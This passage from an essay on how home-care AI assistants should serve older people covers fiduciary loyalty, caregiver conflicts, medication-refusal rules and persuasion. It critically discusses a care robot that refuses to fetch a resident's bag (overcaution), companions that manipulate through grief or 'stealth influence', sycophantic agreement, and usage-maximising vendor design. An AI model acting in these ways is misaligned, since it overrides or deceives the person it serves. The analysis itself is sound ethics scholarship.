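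Benthall and Shekman describe two legal interpretations of loyalty. Under the *obedience* model, the fiduciary follows the principal's directions. Under the *best-interests* model, the fiduciary has more discretion but must use it for the principal's benefit. For example, an email provider may keep deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. They prefer the best-interests model for AI because nobody can give a complex system complete instructions, and because the system's design can manipulate the instructions people give.

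This preference needs a limit in home care. "Best interests" in fiduciary law differs from the test in section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act, and it applies to principals who can decide for themselves. A solicitor who thinks a settlement is poor should say so, but the client decides whether to accept it. Similarly, a loyal assistant warns the woman about the roofer before it sends the £1,800, but calling it a fiduciary gives it no new power to block her payment.

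An assistant's action can also benefit the care network without being loyal to the person receiving care. For example, a nightly message saying that a woman is in bed may let her daughter sleep. Sending it is loyal if the mother wants her daughter to sleep and doesn't mind the message, but not if she hates the message and gains nothing from it.

### Where interests diverge

Meng and colleagues found in interviews that users and caregivers wanted different things from the same systems, and other parties are involved too. The conflicts below are invented.

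| Party | What it may want | A possible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| The person | To stay at home on her own terms | She hides her dizziness so that nobody mentions a care home, although her doctor could change the tablet |
| Relatives | Reassurance | Her daughter wants a message whenever she goes out, and she wants to visit a friend without explaining it |
| Care provider | Fewer calls on its staff | A care home makes its fall alarm less sensitive to spare the night staff, and the alarm misses a slow slide from a chair |
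| Payer | Lower spending | A council sees a month of tablets taken on time and ends the carer's visits, which were also her company |
| Vendor | Revenue, usage and data | The companion keeps her talking at the hour when she used to ring her neighbour, because high usage helps to sell renewals |

A setting that helps staff may help residents too, since staff who get fewer false alarms may respond faster to real ones. One way to check whether a setting serves residents is to ask whether the care home would have chosen the same alarm sensitivity if extra night staff cost nothing. If not, the home is using the setting to ration staff time. That may be unavoidable, but the home should tell residents so instead of describing the change as a way to let them sleep.

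### Depending on the assistant

Relying on an assistant exposes a person to new kinds of harm. London, Razin and colleagues point out in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults* that if a system fails when someone needs it, she may suffer a loss she could have avoided by choosing another kind of help. A woman who replaces her paper diary with a smart speaker will miss her clinic appointment if the speaker does not remind her. She may also have lost the habit of checking dates herself.

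A person who relies on a care assistant is badly placed to supervise it, because configuring and checking it takes the memory and planning that she needs help with. An assistant that anticipates her needs also requires a detailed model of her, and building that model may create sensitive information, such as an estimate of how fast her mind will decline. London and colleagues conclude that there is a strong moral case for designing such assistants as fiduciaries of the user's interests, and that this affects which business models are acceptable. They consider only people who buy and operate the assistant themselves. The case seems even stronger when a daughter or a council buys it, because the user can't switch to a different one herself.

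Usage figures are a particularly doubtful measure of a person's interests. Benthall and Shekman imagine a social media company, Zmeta, on trial because its service is addictive and harmful. Its lawyers argue that it acted in good faith because people's engagement shows what interests them. A court that took account of research on addiction and well-being might find it negligent to treat engagement as a measure of users' best interests. The same doubt applies to the 60 interactions a day that ElliQ's maker reports. People might talk to ElliQ that often because they enjoy a lively companion or because they have nobody else to talk to.

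In *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?* (2026), Green gives the name "care-washing" to products and publicity that sound concerned with well-being, dignity and autonomy but disguise conduct that serves the company. Green, who directs research at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, cites the language of genuine care in the constitution that Anthropic published in January for its model Claude, and an OpenAI policy document that recommends care work to people who lose their jobs. She fears that such language can encourage over-reliance and make the sale of data about vulnerable people look like support. Governments may also give caregivers fewer resources because they see AI as a cure for needs that require investment.

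Green asks whether the companies' concern is genuine but does not test any particular product. Green, Macaskill and Steffeney make the case at greater length in *AI companies are adopting ‘care language’*. Macaskill runs Scottish Care, which represents care providers, and Steffeney runs FamTech.org, a technology hub for the care economy, so their organisations also have a stake in who defines good care. A practical test for care-washing is whether a company stays loyal to the user when that costs it money. For example, the company would let the woman's companion suggest that she ring her neighbour, and end the conversation, when that would serve her better.

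### Six steps towards a fiduciary design

Benthall and Shekman set out six steps for designing a system or auditing an existing one. The answers at each step feed into the next.

Designers begin with the *context*, because nobody is a fiduciary for all purposes. They describe what the setting is for, which roles people have in it and which norms apply. This approach comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which defines privacy as an appropriate flow of information. A fall alarm and an automated companion can run on the same speaker but belong to different contexts, since people expect an alarm to alert somebody.

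*Identification* means naming the principals and ranking them if there are several kinds. This depends on the legal and social context, not on the engineering. A medical system might have patients as its principals but give the staff who operate it a separate interface that follows instructions more strictly.

The designers then *assess* the principals' interests within that context. They can use behaviour, stated preferences, measurements of well-being, or a legal standard for what a reasonable person in that role would want. Behaviour is hard to interpret, as a standard equation from reinforcement learning shows. It gives the value of doing *a* in situation *s* as

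Q(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + β E[V(*s*′) | *s*, *a*]

where r is the immediate reward, V(*s*′) is the value of the situation that follows, E is the expected value, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes future rewards count for less. Suppose the woman's blood-pressure tablet costs her *c* in dizziness tonight and brings a later benefit *B*. If leaving it in the tray is worth zero, she leaves it whenever *c* > β*B*. Her refusal could therefore mean that the dizziness is severe, that she expects little benefit, or that she cares little about the future. Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a fiduciary may have to be more patient than its principal. An assistant that acted on this without asking about side effects could dismiss a sensible complaint as short-sightedness. They also advise against letting the system keep learning people's interests while in use, because it could then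 manipulate what it is supposed to measure.

An assistant with more than one principal, such as a married couple who share it, needs a way to combine their preferences, which is called *aggregation*. No formula can do this perfectly. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that any rule that picks one winner from ranked votes lets one voter decide, allows only two possible outcomes, or can reward people for misstating their preferences. Trust law offers some guidance through the duty of *impartiality*, under which a trustee may treat beneficiaries unequally, but not out of self-interest or favouritism.

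*Loyalty* forbids the designers to build a system that conflicts with its principals' best interests, and it also requires them to follow more specific duties. A duty of *confidentiality* forbids the fiduciary to reveal information for its own benefit. A duty of *disclosure* requires it to tell the principal relevant facts, especially about conflicts of interest, so that she can object. Other duties may limit the data it collects or prohibit manipulative screens.

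*Care* requires the designers to inform themselves properly and guard against foreseeable harm. Benthall and Shekman single out a model's starting assumptions, which matter most when it has little evidence about the case in hand. In Bayesian terms, the odds after the evidence are the starting odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Suppose 80 per cent of a company's customers let a daughter read their conversations, and nothing this woman has done bears on the question. The ratio is then 1, so the model still gives an 80 per cent chance that she would agree, based entirely on what other families chose.

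Benthall and Shekman think these steps may be necessary for complying with the law, which is unsettled, but are never sufficient. Company directors commonly owe their fiduciary duties to shareholders. A law that imposed duties towards users would make disloyalty to users expensive for shareholders as well. Without such a law, a vendor may abandon a promise of loyalty when keeping it becomes costly, unless its contract or another law prevents this.

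### A daughter asks to see the conversations

Suppose the daughter, who pays for the assistant, hears her mother sounding unsteady on the phone and types into her app, "What has Mum been talking about this week?"

The context shows that the mother's existing permissions do not cover letting her daughter read her conversations. She agreed that the alarm could report falls. At the kitchen speaker she talks about the roofer, her late husband and how much her daughter fusses, and nothing about the alarm suggests that she expected her daughter to read that. The mother is also the only principal for these conversations. Paying the bill doesn't make her daughter one, although the daughter might be a principal for her own calendar in the same app.

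The assistant should assess the mother's interests by asking her. She may be glad for her daughter to know about the dizziness but not about the complaints. The mother is the assistant's only principal, so it doesn't have to combine her interests with anyone else's. The daughter's worry still matters, because her mother probably cares about it.

To be loyal to the mother, the assistant must then keep her conversations private and tell her that her daughter asked about them. Telling her could cause a quarrel, so the app should warn the daughter beforehand that her mother will see such requests. The assistant might reply, "Your mother's conversations are private. I can ask her whether there is anything she would like to tell you."

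The assistant should give the same reply every time the daughter asks how her mother is. If it answers "nothing to worry about" in good weeks and "I can't share that" in bad ones, the daughter can infer from the refusal that something is wrong. She may also be right to worry, so the assistant should ask the mother about the unsteadiness and offer to help her ring the doctor.

The mother can agree in advance to what the assistant may report in an emergency. If she cannot decide whether to share a piece of information, even with help, someone has to decide in her best interests. Her inability to decide does not entitle her daughter to the whole archive. An attorney who manages her money may need to know about the £1,800, but not what she says about her marriage.

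### What older adults and caregivers wanted

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have asked older adults whom an assistant should work for, using speed dating, a method in which participants view and discuss a series of short illustrated stories about possible technologies. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) made 25 stories in which an agent might face a conflict between an older adult and her caregivers. They interviewed 18 healthy older adults, ten with early cognitive decline, and the caregivers of those ten. Chang and colleagues (2025), whose storyboards supplied several of the earlier examples of intervention, examined how far an agent should intervene and in what role.

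| Group | Whom the agent should work for (2024) | What part it should play (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy older adults | For them at first, deciding as they would, then increasingly for caregivers if they declined | A tool in the background, under their control |
| Older adults with cognitive decline or memory problems | Increasingly for caregivers, deciding as the caregivers would | A visible advocate that speaks up for them as they become less able to |
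| Caregivers | Increasingly for caregivers as decline progressed | A helper under the caregivers' control, often with the final decision left to them |

The two studies conflict over people whose abilities are declining. An advocate is most useful when it can disagree with the caregivers, but an agent that decides as they do will rarely disagree. *Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (2024) links the shift towards caregivers with the hope of reducing their burden. In the 2025 study, a 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted the bot written into her legal paperwork, like a will, so it could help carry out her wishes about her last days. Chang and colleagues took this as a sign that people fear their decision-makers may not know or follow what they want.

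A healthy 73-year-old told researchers about a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was afraid to find another lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an agent could take the mother's side without anyone suspecting it of self-interest, and most participants made a similar assumption. An 80-year-old woman called the agent "objective", unlike "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom". But a son who controls the settings can limit his mother's freedom through the agent, and she may object less because she thinks it is neutral.

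Participants also disagreed about reporting. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that her children could ask the agent about her driving and that it would "rat you out". A 69-year-old man said his children would need to know if he often made mistakes with money. Caregivers wanted to choose whom the agent told, partly to protect the older adult's image. Some feared it would report their own remarks to the police.

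These were reactions to drawings of an agent, so they may not predict how people would behave with a real one. Participants in the 2025 study classified themselves, and seven of the 16 in the healthy group said in the questionnaire that they had memory problems. The groups also differed in more than their health. Healthy participants saw stories about healthy characters, while the pairs saw characters with memory impairment, so some of the difference in their reactions may come from the stories. The people with memory problems also answered in sessions shared with their caregivers, where it would be hard to say that the caregiver should not control the agent. Neither study followed anyone as their abilities declined.

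### Secrets in care coordination

The things people already hide from their families are better evidence than their views on an imaginary agent. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten lower-income older adults who reported cognitive decline, each with one of their caregivers. They met each pair three times, about a week apart, and asked how the two planned errands, meals and appointments, and what went wrong.

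The older adults told each helper only what the task required. A neighbour who gave someone a lift usually heard the time and the destination, but not the reason for the appointment. Many also told friends about needs that they hid from their adult children. One 86-year-old woman used a power wheelchair and had a catheter, and neighbours came in every morning to help her dress. She left her front door unlocked for them and did not tell her son about the arrangement. He worked full time, had three children and sometimes got angry that she did not ask him for more help.

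An assistant with a door sensor might tell an older woman's son that her door had been unlocked all night. The message would be accurate and might make her safer, but it could also reveal the arrangement with her neighbours that lets her manage without him. An assistant that served her interests would talk to her about the door first, and perhaps suggest a lock that the neighbours can open. Lee and colleagues conclude that designers should not assume that full transparency always benefits older adults.

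Secrecy also had drawbacks. People skipped meals, put off bathing, cancelled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings they could easily trip over, seemingly partly to spare their caregivers. Lee and colleagues suspect that these compromises, meant to keep people at home, may hasten the crisis that forces them out. An assistant that simply honoured a person's wish not to be a burden would help her neglect herself.

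They suggest that an agent could notice such problems early, send a small practical request to a nearby helper and later send distant relatives a short summary. That summary could still reveal what the 86-year-old was hiding from her son, so the assistant should ask her before sending it. The pairs already used a practice that seems safer, which the researchers call *piggybacking*. For example, a neighbour who is already going to the pharmacy also picks up the prescription, and needs to know only what to collect.

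Only one of the ten caregivers was an adult child, so the interviews provide little evidence of how the children would have seen these secrets. The researchers also chose not to ask participants to imagine an agent, and it is still unknown whether people would trust one with the same information.

### Should loyalty shift to the caregivers?

The proposed shift deserves serious consideration. Participants in Chang and colleagues' 2024 study, including people already in decline, wanted it. Caregivers do more of the work as impairment progresses, and if they become exhausted, the person may have to leave her home. Someone also has to give the assistant instructions when she no longer can.

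But changing permissions is enough to do all of this. The daughter can take over setting the reminder times, receive a weekly note about missed tablets and, if she has the authority, decide about payments that her mother can't weigh. None of these changes requires the assistant to put the daughter's interests first. Similarly, someone with power of attorney still has to act in the best interests of the person they represent.

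Suppose the mother later has dementia and loves an evening walk, but can no longer judge the traffic. The walks worry her daughter, who wants them to stop. If only the permissions have passed to the daughter, she may decide the arrangements, but she has to consider what the walk means to her mother and whether a neighbour could go along. The assistant can tell her that her mother asks for the walk every day. If the assistant's loyalty has also passed to the daughter, her worry is enough to end the walks, and the assistant has no reason to mention that her mother misses them.

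Another argument against gradually shifting the assistant's loyalty is that the person would lose it just as she became least able to notice or object to a restriction. Permissions should also change one decision at a time, with a reason and a date for review.

The mother can still ask the assistant to avoid disturbing her daughter. If she says, "Don't wake her unless I'm hurt," then protecting her daughter's sleep is part of serving the mother. The assistant must also respect other people's rights, even though it works for the mother. The daughter may refuse to take calls at night, and the assistant may not lie to her or commit her time without asking her, just as a lawyer may not deceive the other side for a client.

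The proposal is harder to apply to people without children. In the 2024 study by Chang and colleagues, participants without children imagined a closer relationship with the agent and were more willing to hand control directly to it. This could leave the vendor in charge, with no relative to notice if the agent began acting to increase the company's revenue. People in this position need a named person outside the company, such as a friend, an advocate or a professional attorney, who can inspect the settings and change them on their behalf.

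## Choosing how strongly to intervene

An assistant that works for the 81-year-old woman still has to decide what to do about the blood-pressure tablet in the tray. She has told it that the tablets make her dizzy and that she is not taking one tonight. It could accept that, bring the tablet up again or tell a care worker. Any of these might serve her interests, depending on how much is at stake and what she would mind.

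### Proportion and the least restrictive option

An intervention is *proportionate* if the harm it is likely to prevent is large enough to justify the burden it places on the person. The *least restrictive option* is the one that limits her rights and freedom least while serving the purpose as well as the alternatives. An intervention can be proportionate without being the least restrictive option. After a fall, for example, calling an ambulance may be proportionate because hours on a cold floor can kill, but there is a less restrictive option if a neighbour with a key could safely help her up.

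English law applies both ideas to people who lack capacity. Under section 1 of the Mental Capacity Act, anyone acting for such a person must first consider whether a less restrictive act would achieve the purpose as effectively. Section 6 allows restraint, which includes using force against someone who resists, only if whoever restrains the person reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm.

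Engineers can sometimes create a milder option. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) describes research by Kim and colleagues on a bathroom camera that detects falls. Medical staff wanted the filming to stop when the older person asked, but caregivers thought they had to watch to do their job. The findings led to software that analyses the movement of the person's joints instead of storing the camera data. This intrudes less on the person's privacy, although it will not satisfy somebody who wants no camera in the bathroom.

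### The medication dilemma

In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) included medication reminders among the problems they used to teach ethical priorities to software. When a patient refused a medicine, their earlier program, EthEl, could accept the refusal, remind the patient again or notify an overseer, probably a doctor.

The overseer enters when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how soon that benefit would be lost. As the hours pass, EthEl raises its scores for the harm done and the benefit lost. It issues a reminder once reminding becomes ethically preferable to silence, and notifies the overseer once notifying does. If missing a medicine can do little harm, EthEl may never notify the overseer.

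These inputs describe the medicine but not the patient's reason for refusing it. If the woman refuses her tablet because it makes her dizzy, EthEl would treat her the same as someone who refuses because of the taste, unless the overseer changed the figures.

EthEl's priorities came from a different problem, in which a health-care worker must decide whether to try again to change a patient's mind. A learning program found a rule from four of the 18 possible cases, and the rule also gave the accepted answer in the other 14. It says that the worker should challenge a decision if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either do any harm or lose a great deal of benefit. EthEl applies the same rule, but with "notify the overseer" in place of "try again". That substitution is doubtful because notifying the overseer discloses the matter to someone else, which trying again does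 not. The rule also depends on whether the decision is fully autonomous, which an assistant can't reliably tell.

A later version, described in Anderson and Anderson (2017), has a milder step before notification. The robot can charge its battery, remind, engage with the patient, warn, notify or look for a task. It weighs seven duties, including keeping commitments, minimising harm and respecting autonomy. It takes "refused medication" and "ignored warning" as separate inputs, so it can respond differently to someone who has only refused and someone who has refused after hearing the risks.

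### Learning priorities from ethicists

GenEth learns such priorities through a dialogue with an ethicist. It scores each act only by how far it satisfies or violates certain duties, and compares two acts by subtracting one set of scores from the other. The ethicist decides which act is right in each case. The program starts with a rule under which every act is preferable to every other. It then raises the minimum scores in the rule until the rule no longer approves anything the ethicist rejected. If this also excludes an act the ethicist approved, the program adds another clause to cover it.

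An invented example with two duties, preventing harm and respecting autonomy, shows how this works. Someone refuses a vitamin. Telling a care worker prevents no more harm than leaving her alone but scores 2 points lower on autonomy, a difference of (0, −2). The ethicist says to leave her alone. Someone else refuses a medicine that is dangerous to miss. Telling scores 4 points higher on preventing harm and 2 lower on autonomy, or (4, −2), and the ethicist says to tell. One rule that fits both judgements is that an act is preferable if either

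- it scores at least 1 point higher on preventing harm, or
- it scores no more than 3 points lower on preventing harm and no more than 1 point lower on autonomy.

Suppose that for the blood-pressure tablet the difference is (1, −2). The first clause favours telling and the second favours leaving her alone, so the rule treats the acts as tied. If the ethicist then says to leave her alone, the program raises the minimum in the first clause from 1 to 2. The answer for her tablet therefore depends on whether anyone included a case like hers.

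This method lets people trace an action to a clause, and the clause to the cases behind it. Anderson and Anderson report an earlier proof that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results cannot capture how the duties interact.

In a test of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions about medication reminders, reconsidering treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent, and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of the five worked on the project and agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions also came from cases the program had learned from.

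The most disputed topic was whether a health-care worker should accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again, which is similar to the problem of the woman's tablet. Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions that ethicists disagree about. A stricter test would also include the views of older people, who might reject a reminder approved by all five ethicists.

### A robot with an adjustable character

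Ethicists in one place may also give answers that people elsewhere would not accept. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) argue that ethical requirements vary even between parts of the same region, so a robot may need different settings in different places. Their design draws on virtue ethics, which starts from good character instead of rules or consequences. Installers adjust the robot by giving it a character that suits the place where it works.

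A simulation tested this with an elder-care robot facing the medication dilemma. It compared four characters across six cases, scored autonomy and included ratings from two ethicists. The simulation shows that installers can tune the robot without writing a separate program for each place. It can't show how a real person would react to any of the characters, and two ethicists are too few to establish which one is best.

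A robot may suit the place where it works but not the person it cares for. A care home might prefer a robot that reports every missed tablet, while one resident wants her refusals kept private. She should be able to choose what the robot reports about her own medicines, within the limits safety requires.

### An expected-harm rule

GenEth's rules leave out probability, and Anderson and Anderson would have other parts of the system estimate how likely each outcome is. A *prima facie* duty is one that a stronger duty can override. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that a properly programmed agent may eventually have only one duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, or make it good enough.

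A simpler rule uses expected harm. The assistant should interfere only if

*p* × *h* × *s* > *c*

where *p* is the probability of harm if nobody interferes, *h* is the size of the harm, *s* is the share of it that interfering would avert, and *c* is the cost of interfering. The first two terms correspond to the likelihood and seriousness of harm in section 6 of the Act. The third matters because a care worker may fail to change the person's mind.

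All the figures here are invented. One unit of harm is as bad as the woman finds an hour of dizziness. Missing a vitamin has a 0.001 chance of causing 5 units of harm. Missing an anticoagulant, a drug some people take to prevent strokes, risks a stroke, which would cause 10,000 units. The chance of a stroke is 0.0002 after one missed dose, 0.0004 after two in a row and 0.001 after three. Explaining what the medicine is for and asking again reduces the expected harm by 20 per cent and has a downside of 0.1 units. Telling a care worker reduces it by 60 per cent and has a downside of 2 units.

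| Refused dose | Expected harm (*p* × *h*) | Net gain from asking again | Net gain from telling a care worker | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 0.005 | −0.099 | −1.997 | Accept the refusal |
| Anticoagulant, first evening | 2 | 0.3 | −0.8 | Ask again |
| Anticoagulant, second evening | 4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | Ask again |
| Anticoagulant, third evening | 10 | 1.9 | 4.0 | Tell a care worker |

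On the second evening, telling the care worker satisfies the rule because it prevents 2.4 units of harm and causes 2. But asking again has a larger net benefit. The assistant therefore has to compare each intervention with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. Otherwise, it could choose a strong intervention when a milder one would do better.

The results are sensitive to the guesses. If the chance of a stroke after three missed doses were 0.0002, the assistant should only ask again. If being reported would humiliate the woman enough to count as 10 units of harm instead of 2, the assistant should not tell the care worker even on the third evening. A clinician has to supply the medical figures, and the best way to find out what the woman would mind is to ask her.

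The harms counted against an intervention must also include those it causes when it succeeds. If the care worker persuades her to take the blood-pressure tablet, the tablet could make her dizzy enough to fall, but a system that counts only missed doses would still record that evening as a success.

### When to ask first

The assistant has not yet asked why she is refusing the anticoagulant. Her doctor may have told her to stop it before an operation, in which case telling a care worker would not prevent any harm. Asking her would reveal this, but it takes time and may annoy her.

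Suppose *q* is the chance that she has such a reason, and *G* is the harm that telling a care worker would avert if she doesn't. Asking costs *k*, and the delay loses a share *d* of *G*. If she gives a good reason the assistant drops the matter, and otherwise it tells the care worker. The expected net gains are then:

- telling at once: (1 − *q*)*G* − *c*
- asking first: (1 − *q*)[(1 − *d*)*G* − *c*] − *k*.

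Asking first is better when

*q* × *c* > *k* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *G*

The left side is the expected needless intrusion that asking avoids, and the right side is the bother of asking plus the expected loss from waiting.

For the third missed anticoagulant, *G* is 6 and *c* is 2. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance of a good reason, asking reduces the net gain by 0.1, and a few minutes' delay reduces the benefit by 1 per cent. Asking first gives a net gain of about 2.7, compared with 2.2 for telling the care worker at once. With the other figures unchanged, asking first is better whenever the chance of a good reason is above about 8 per cent.

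The assistant has much less time after a fall. Suppose help would avert 50 units of harm if she is hurt, and the other costs and probabilities stay the same. Ten seconds of questions might lose 0.1 per cent of that benefit. The right side is then 0.135, well below the 0.6 on the left, so the assistant should speak to her immediately, before calling anyone. Waiting ten minutes for an answer might lose 20 per cent, which raises the right side to 7.1. If she doesn't answer, the assistant should therefore call someone soon.

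This calculation probably undervalues asking, because the only benefit it includes is the chance that her answer makes telling someone pointless. When asked, she might also remember what the tablet is for and decide to take it, or ask for an appointment to discuss her dizziness. The calculation also assumes that she answers truthfully and that the assistant understands her.

### Does this put a price on autonomy?

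One objection is that nobody should assign a numerical penalty to overruling a person. A large enough predicted harm can outweigh any finite penalty, so the rule could justify forcing a competent woman to swallow a tablet. Whoever chooses the numbers can also decide the outcome in advance. A company that wants to report better medication figures could set the penalty for overruling a refusal close to zero.

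One reply is to treat some rights as fixed limits. The software first removes any option that would violate them, and the formula compares only the rest. If the woman has capacity, the software would remove hiding the tablet in her tea, lying about what it is and switching off her television until she takes it, however great the estimated harm. Designers can write such limits as SLEEC rules, which state what to do, when and with what exceptions.

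The limits still need careful wording. "Never report a refusal unless serious harm is likely" makes the assistant weigh harms again, because it must judge which ones are serious. It doesn't have to do this if the exception applies only when an assessor has found that the person can't make this decision. But a limit without exceptions can be dangerous. If the assistant had promised never to call anyone after a fall, it would have to keep that promise even after she stopped answering.

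The trade-off remains even if nobody puts numbers on it. A rule to tell the care worker after three missed doses implies that a third missed dose justifies the intrusion and a second does not. Writing down the estimates lets the woman, her doctor and her daughter see where they disagree. The formula is useful for this, as long as nobody treats its results as precise.

### Scoring autonomy by how well help fits

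Wilson and Tickle-Degnen (2018), in *Towards a Computational Model of Dignity to Guide Autonomous Assistive Robots*, put autonomy itself into a formula. They start from a manual for occupational therapists that lists nine levels of assistance, from spoken encouragement to doing the whole task. Too much help can make a person dependent, and too little can leave her stuck. Their score is

autonomy = (*c* − |need − assistance|) / *c*

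where *c* now means the largest possible gap between the help a person needs and the help she gets. The score is 1 when help matches need exactly.

In one example, a robot helps someone sort pills into a weekly grid. After her first mistake, the robot estimates her need for help at 2 and says there may be a mistake somewhere. If she hesitates and looks at the robot, it raises the estimate to 3 and suggests moving the blue pill to Tuesday. This is sensible for a task that she wants to finish, because she first gets the chance to correct the mistake herself.

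The formula has no term for refusal. The robot estimates need from progress towards a goal, the time since the last progress and signs that the person wants help. Suppose the goal is for the woman to swallow the blood-pressure tablet. She makes no progress, so her estimated need may rise to the top level, 9. Putting the tablet in her mouth is level 9 assistance and would score a perfect 1. Offering only a word of encouragement is level 1 assistance and would score 0, because the gap of 8 levels is the largest possible. The formula would therefore give forcing her a higher autonomy score than leaving the choice to her.

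Wilson and Tickle-Degnen do not recommend this. They write that people with the necessary abilities should be free to judge how to follow a care plan, and they describe the model as a first step. But a robot that followed only the formula would ignore that principle. The score is also poor evidence of the robot's success, because the robot calculates it from its own estimate of need. A robot that matches its help perfectly to a wrong estimate still scores 1.

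The published rule for selecting an action also lacks the absolute-value bars that appear in the autonomy score. If a programmer followed it literally and minimised need minus assistance, the robot would always choose the most assistance available, which is the opposite of the principle of minimal help. The surrounding text makes the intended meaning clear.

### Robots that refuse requests

When the woman refuses the tablet, she is asking the assistant to leave her alone. In other cases, a person asks for something and the assistant has to decide whether to refuse. *Intelligent disobedience* is refusing an instruction because carrying it out would cause harm. The term comes from guide dog training, where dogs learn to disobey unsafe commands.

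In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to an invented resident named Mohammed. He has respiratory problems and depression, and misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room. The bag may contain cigarettes, so the robot offers him nearby gum instead, but he insists on the bag.

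The robot works through five steps. Its *global objectives* include keeping residents healthy and safe, and its *local objective* is to help Mohammed relax. It uses *plan recognition* to work out how he intends to relax, and concludes from his insistence that he wants to smoke. It then runs a *consistency check* and finds that smoking conflicts with protecting his health. In *mediation*, it looks for a response that resolves the conflict. It refuses to bring the bag, explains why, and suggests meditation, gum or talking to a nurse.

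Paster and colleagues recognise several weaknesses in their framework. It doesn't settle which ethical considerations should count. It assumes that Mohammed and the robot share the goal of protecting his health, although he might prefer to smoke. He may also want his phone, which could be in the same bag. The researchers propose tests in a simulation, in a video game and with people acting out the scene, but report no results.

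A guide dog that stops its handler from stepping towards an unseen car acts on information the handler lacks, and the handler wants to avoid being hit. The robot's refusal is harder to justify because Mohammed probably knows what is in his bag and what smoking does to his lungs. The robot could ask what he needs from the bag, or bring it and remind him that he can't smoke indoors. If he can't easily walk to the next room, the refusal also keeps him from his own belongings, which goes well beyond enforcing a smoking ban.

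An assistant can also protect a person's choice by disobeying an instruction. If the woman's daughter tells the assistant to keep asking until her mother takes the tablet, the loyal response is to refuse.

### How people judge pressure from robots

In *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo and colleagues asked people to judge stories in which a patient refuses medication and a doctor orders a nurse, either a human or an advanced robot, to give it by force. Participants preferred nurses who respected the refusal, whether human or robot, and found forced medication less acceptable from a robot than from a human. These reactions to an extreme, imagined act are weak evidence of how people would judge a second polite reminder, but they suggest that a doctor's instruction would not make force by a robot acceptable to the public.

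Other research finds that people make exceptions for safety. As Zhong and Schmiedel recount, Sorell and Draper proposed six values for robots in older people's homes and put autonomy first. Focus groups of older adults and caregivers agreed with that priority except where safety was at risk. Kim and colleagues also asked caregivers and medical staff about an older person who did not take medication despite a robot's reminders. The two groups had differed over the bathroom camera but reached similar decisions about the medication. We can't infer from their agreement whether the person refusing the medication would have agreed.

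Zhong and Schmiedel studied a robot meant to bring nursing-home residents to therapy on time and reduce the staff's workload. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. In interviews, they discussed each of the robot's six tasks and chose the three most important values for each from a set of 14 cards. The study also included two focus groups, one of which watched demonstrations with an actual robot. Participants raised several values, some of which conflicted: safety, trust, care, privacy, autonomy, and two that earlier research had largely neglected, calmness and collaboration.

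The six tasks are to receive the assignment, find the resident, remind her, guide her, stay in contact on the way and hand her over at the therapy room. None of them covers what to do if she doesn't want to go. A designer who started from this list could easily build a robot that treats her refusal as a failed task. The robot needs a way to end the trip, perhaps by asking whether she wants another time and telling the therapist that she isn't coming. It doesn't need to say why. Telling the therapist intrudes less on her privacy than reporting the refused tablet to her daughter, because the therapist is already expecting her.

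### Why persuasion is not always mild

Persuasion is one of the milder forms of intervention because the person can still say no. But it can be harder to object to than a blocked payment that the person can see, because someone who has been skilfully persuaded may not know there is anything to object to.

An assistant can influence a decision by presenting one option as the caring choice, putting the alternatives in a convenient order, or gently repeating a recommendation until it feels like the person's own idea. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) calls this "stealth influence". Every statement the assistant makes may be true, and people have little reason to be on guard because it seems warm and unthreatening.

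An assistant that has helped the woman for months could do this very effectively. It might say that her late husband would have wanted her to look after herself, or that it worries when she skips a tablet. The first remark uses her grief, and the second claims a feeling the assistant may not have. Neither gives her a medical reason to take the tablet. If the company trains the assistant to increase the number of doses taken, training may favour such remarks because they work. In the expected-harm rule, a more effective message has a higher *s*, but the assistant must also count a higher *c* if the message works by bypassing her judgement.

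Sim and colleagues' proxy workshops offer a little evidence that an AI's explanations can shift people's judgements. Xu and colleagues make a philosophical argument and do not measure how often covert influence succeeds.

They also warn about *sycophancy*, the tendency of systems tuned for user satisfaction to agree with people and abandon correct answers under pressure. If she sounded annoyed, an assistant that never argued for its advice might tell her that skipping an anticoagulant is fine. That would avoid an argument but mislead her about a serious risk.

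Xu and colleagues recommend that assistants make alternatives visible, support the person's own reasoning and "never treat agreement as authorization". Taken literally, the last requirement is too strong. If the woman hears the relevant facts, changes her mind and takes the tablet, she has made a decision that others should respect. The requirement is more convincing as a warning against relying on agreement that the assistant obtained by pressure, and against treating agreement to one act, such as taking a tablet tonight, as agreement to another, such as messaging her daughter.

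For the blood-pressure tablet, the assistant could say, "This tablet is for your blood pressure. You said it makes you dizzy. I can help you ring the pharmacist now, write it down for your doctor, or leave it." It should mention any particular danger of missing this drug, using information from her doctor or pharmacist. If she chooses to leave it, the assistant should stop asking about it for the rest of the evening.

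## Writing intervention rules and finding their conflicts

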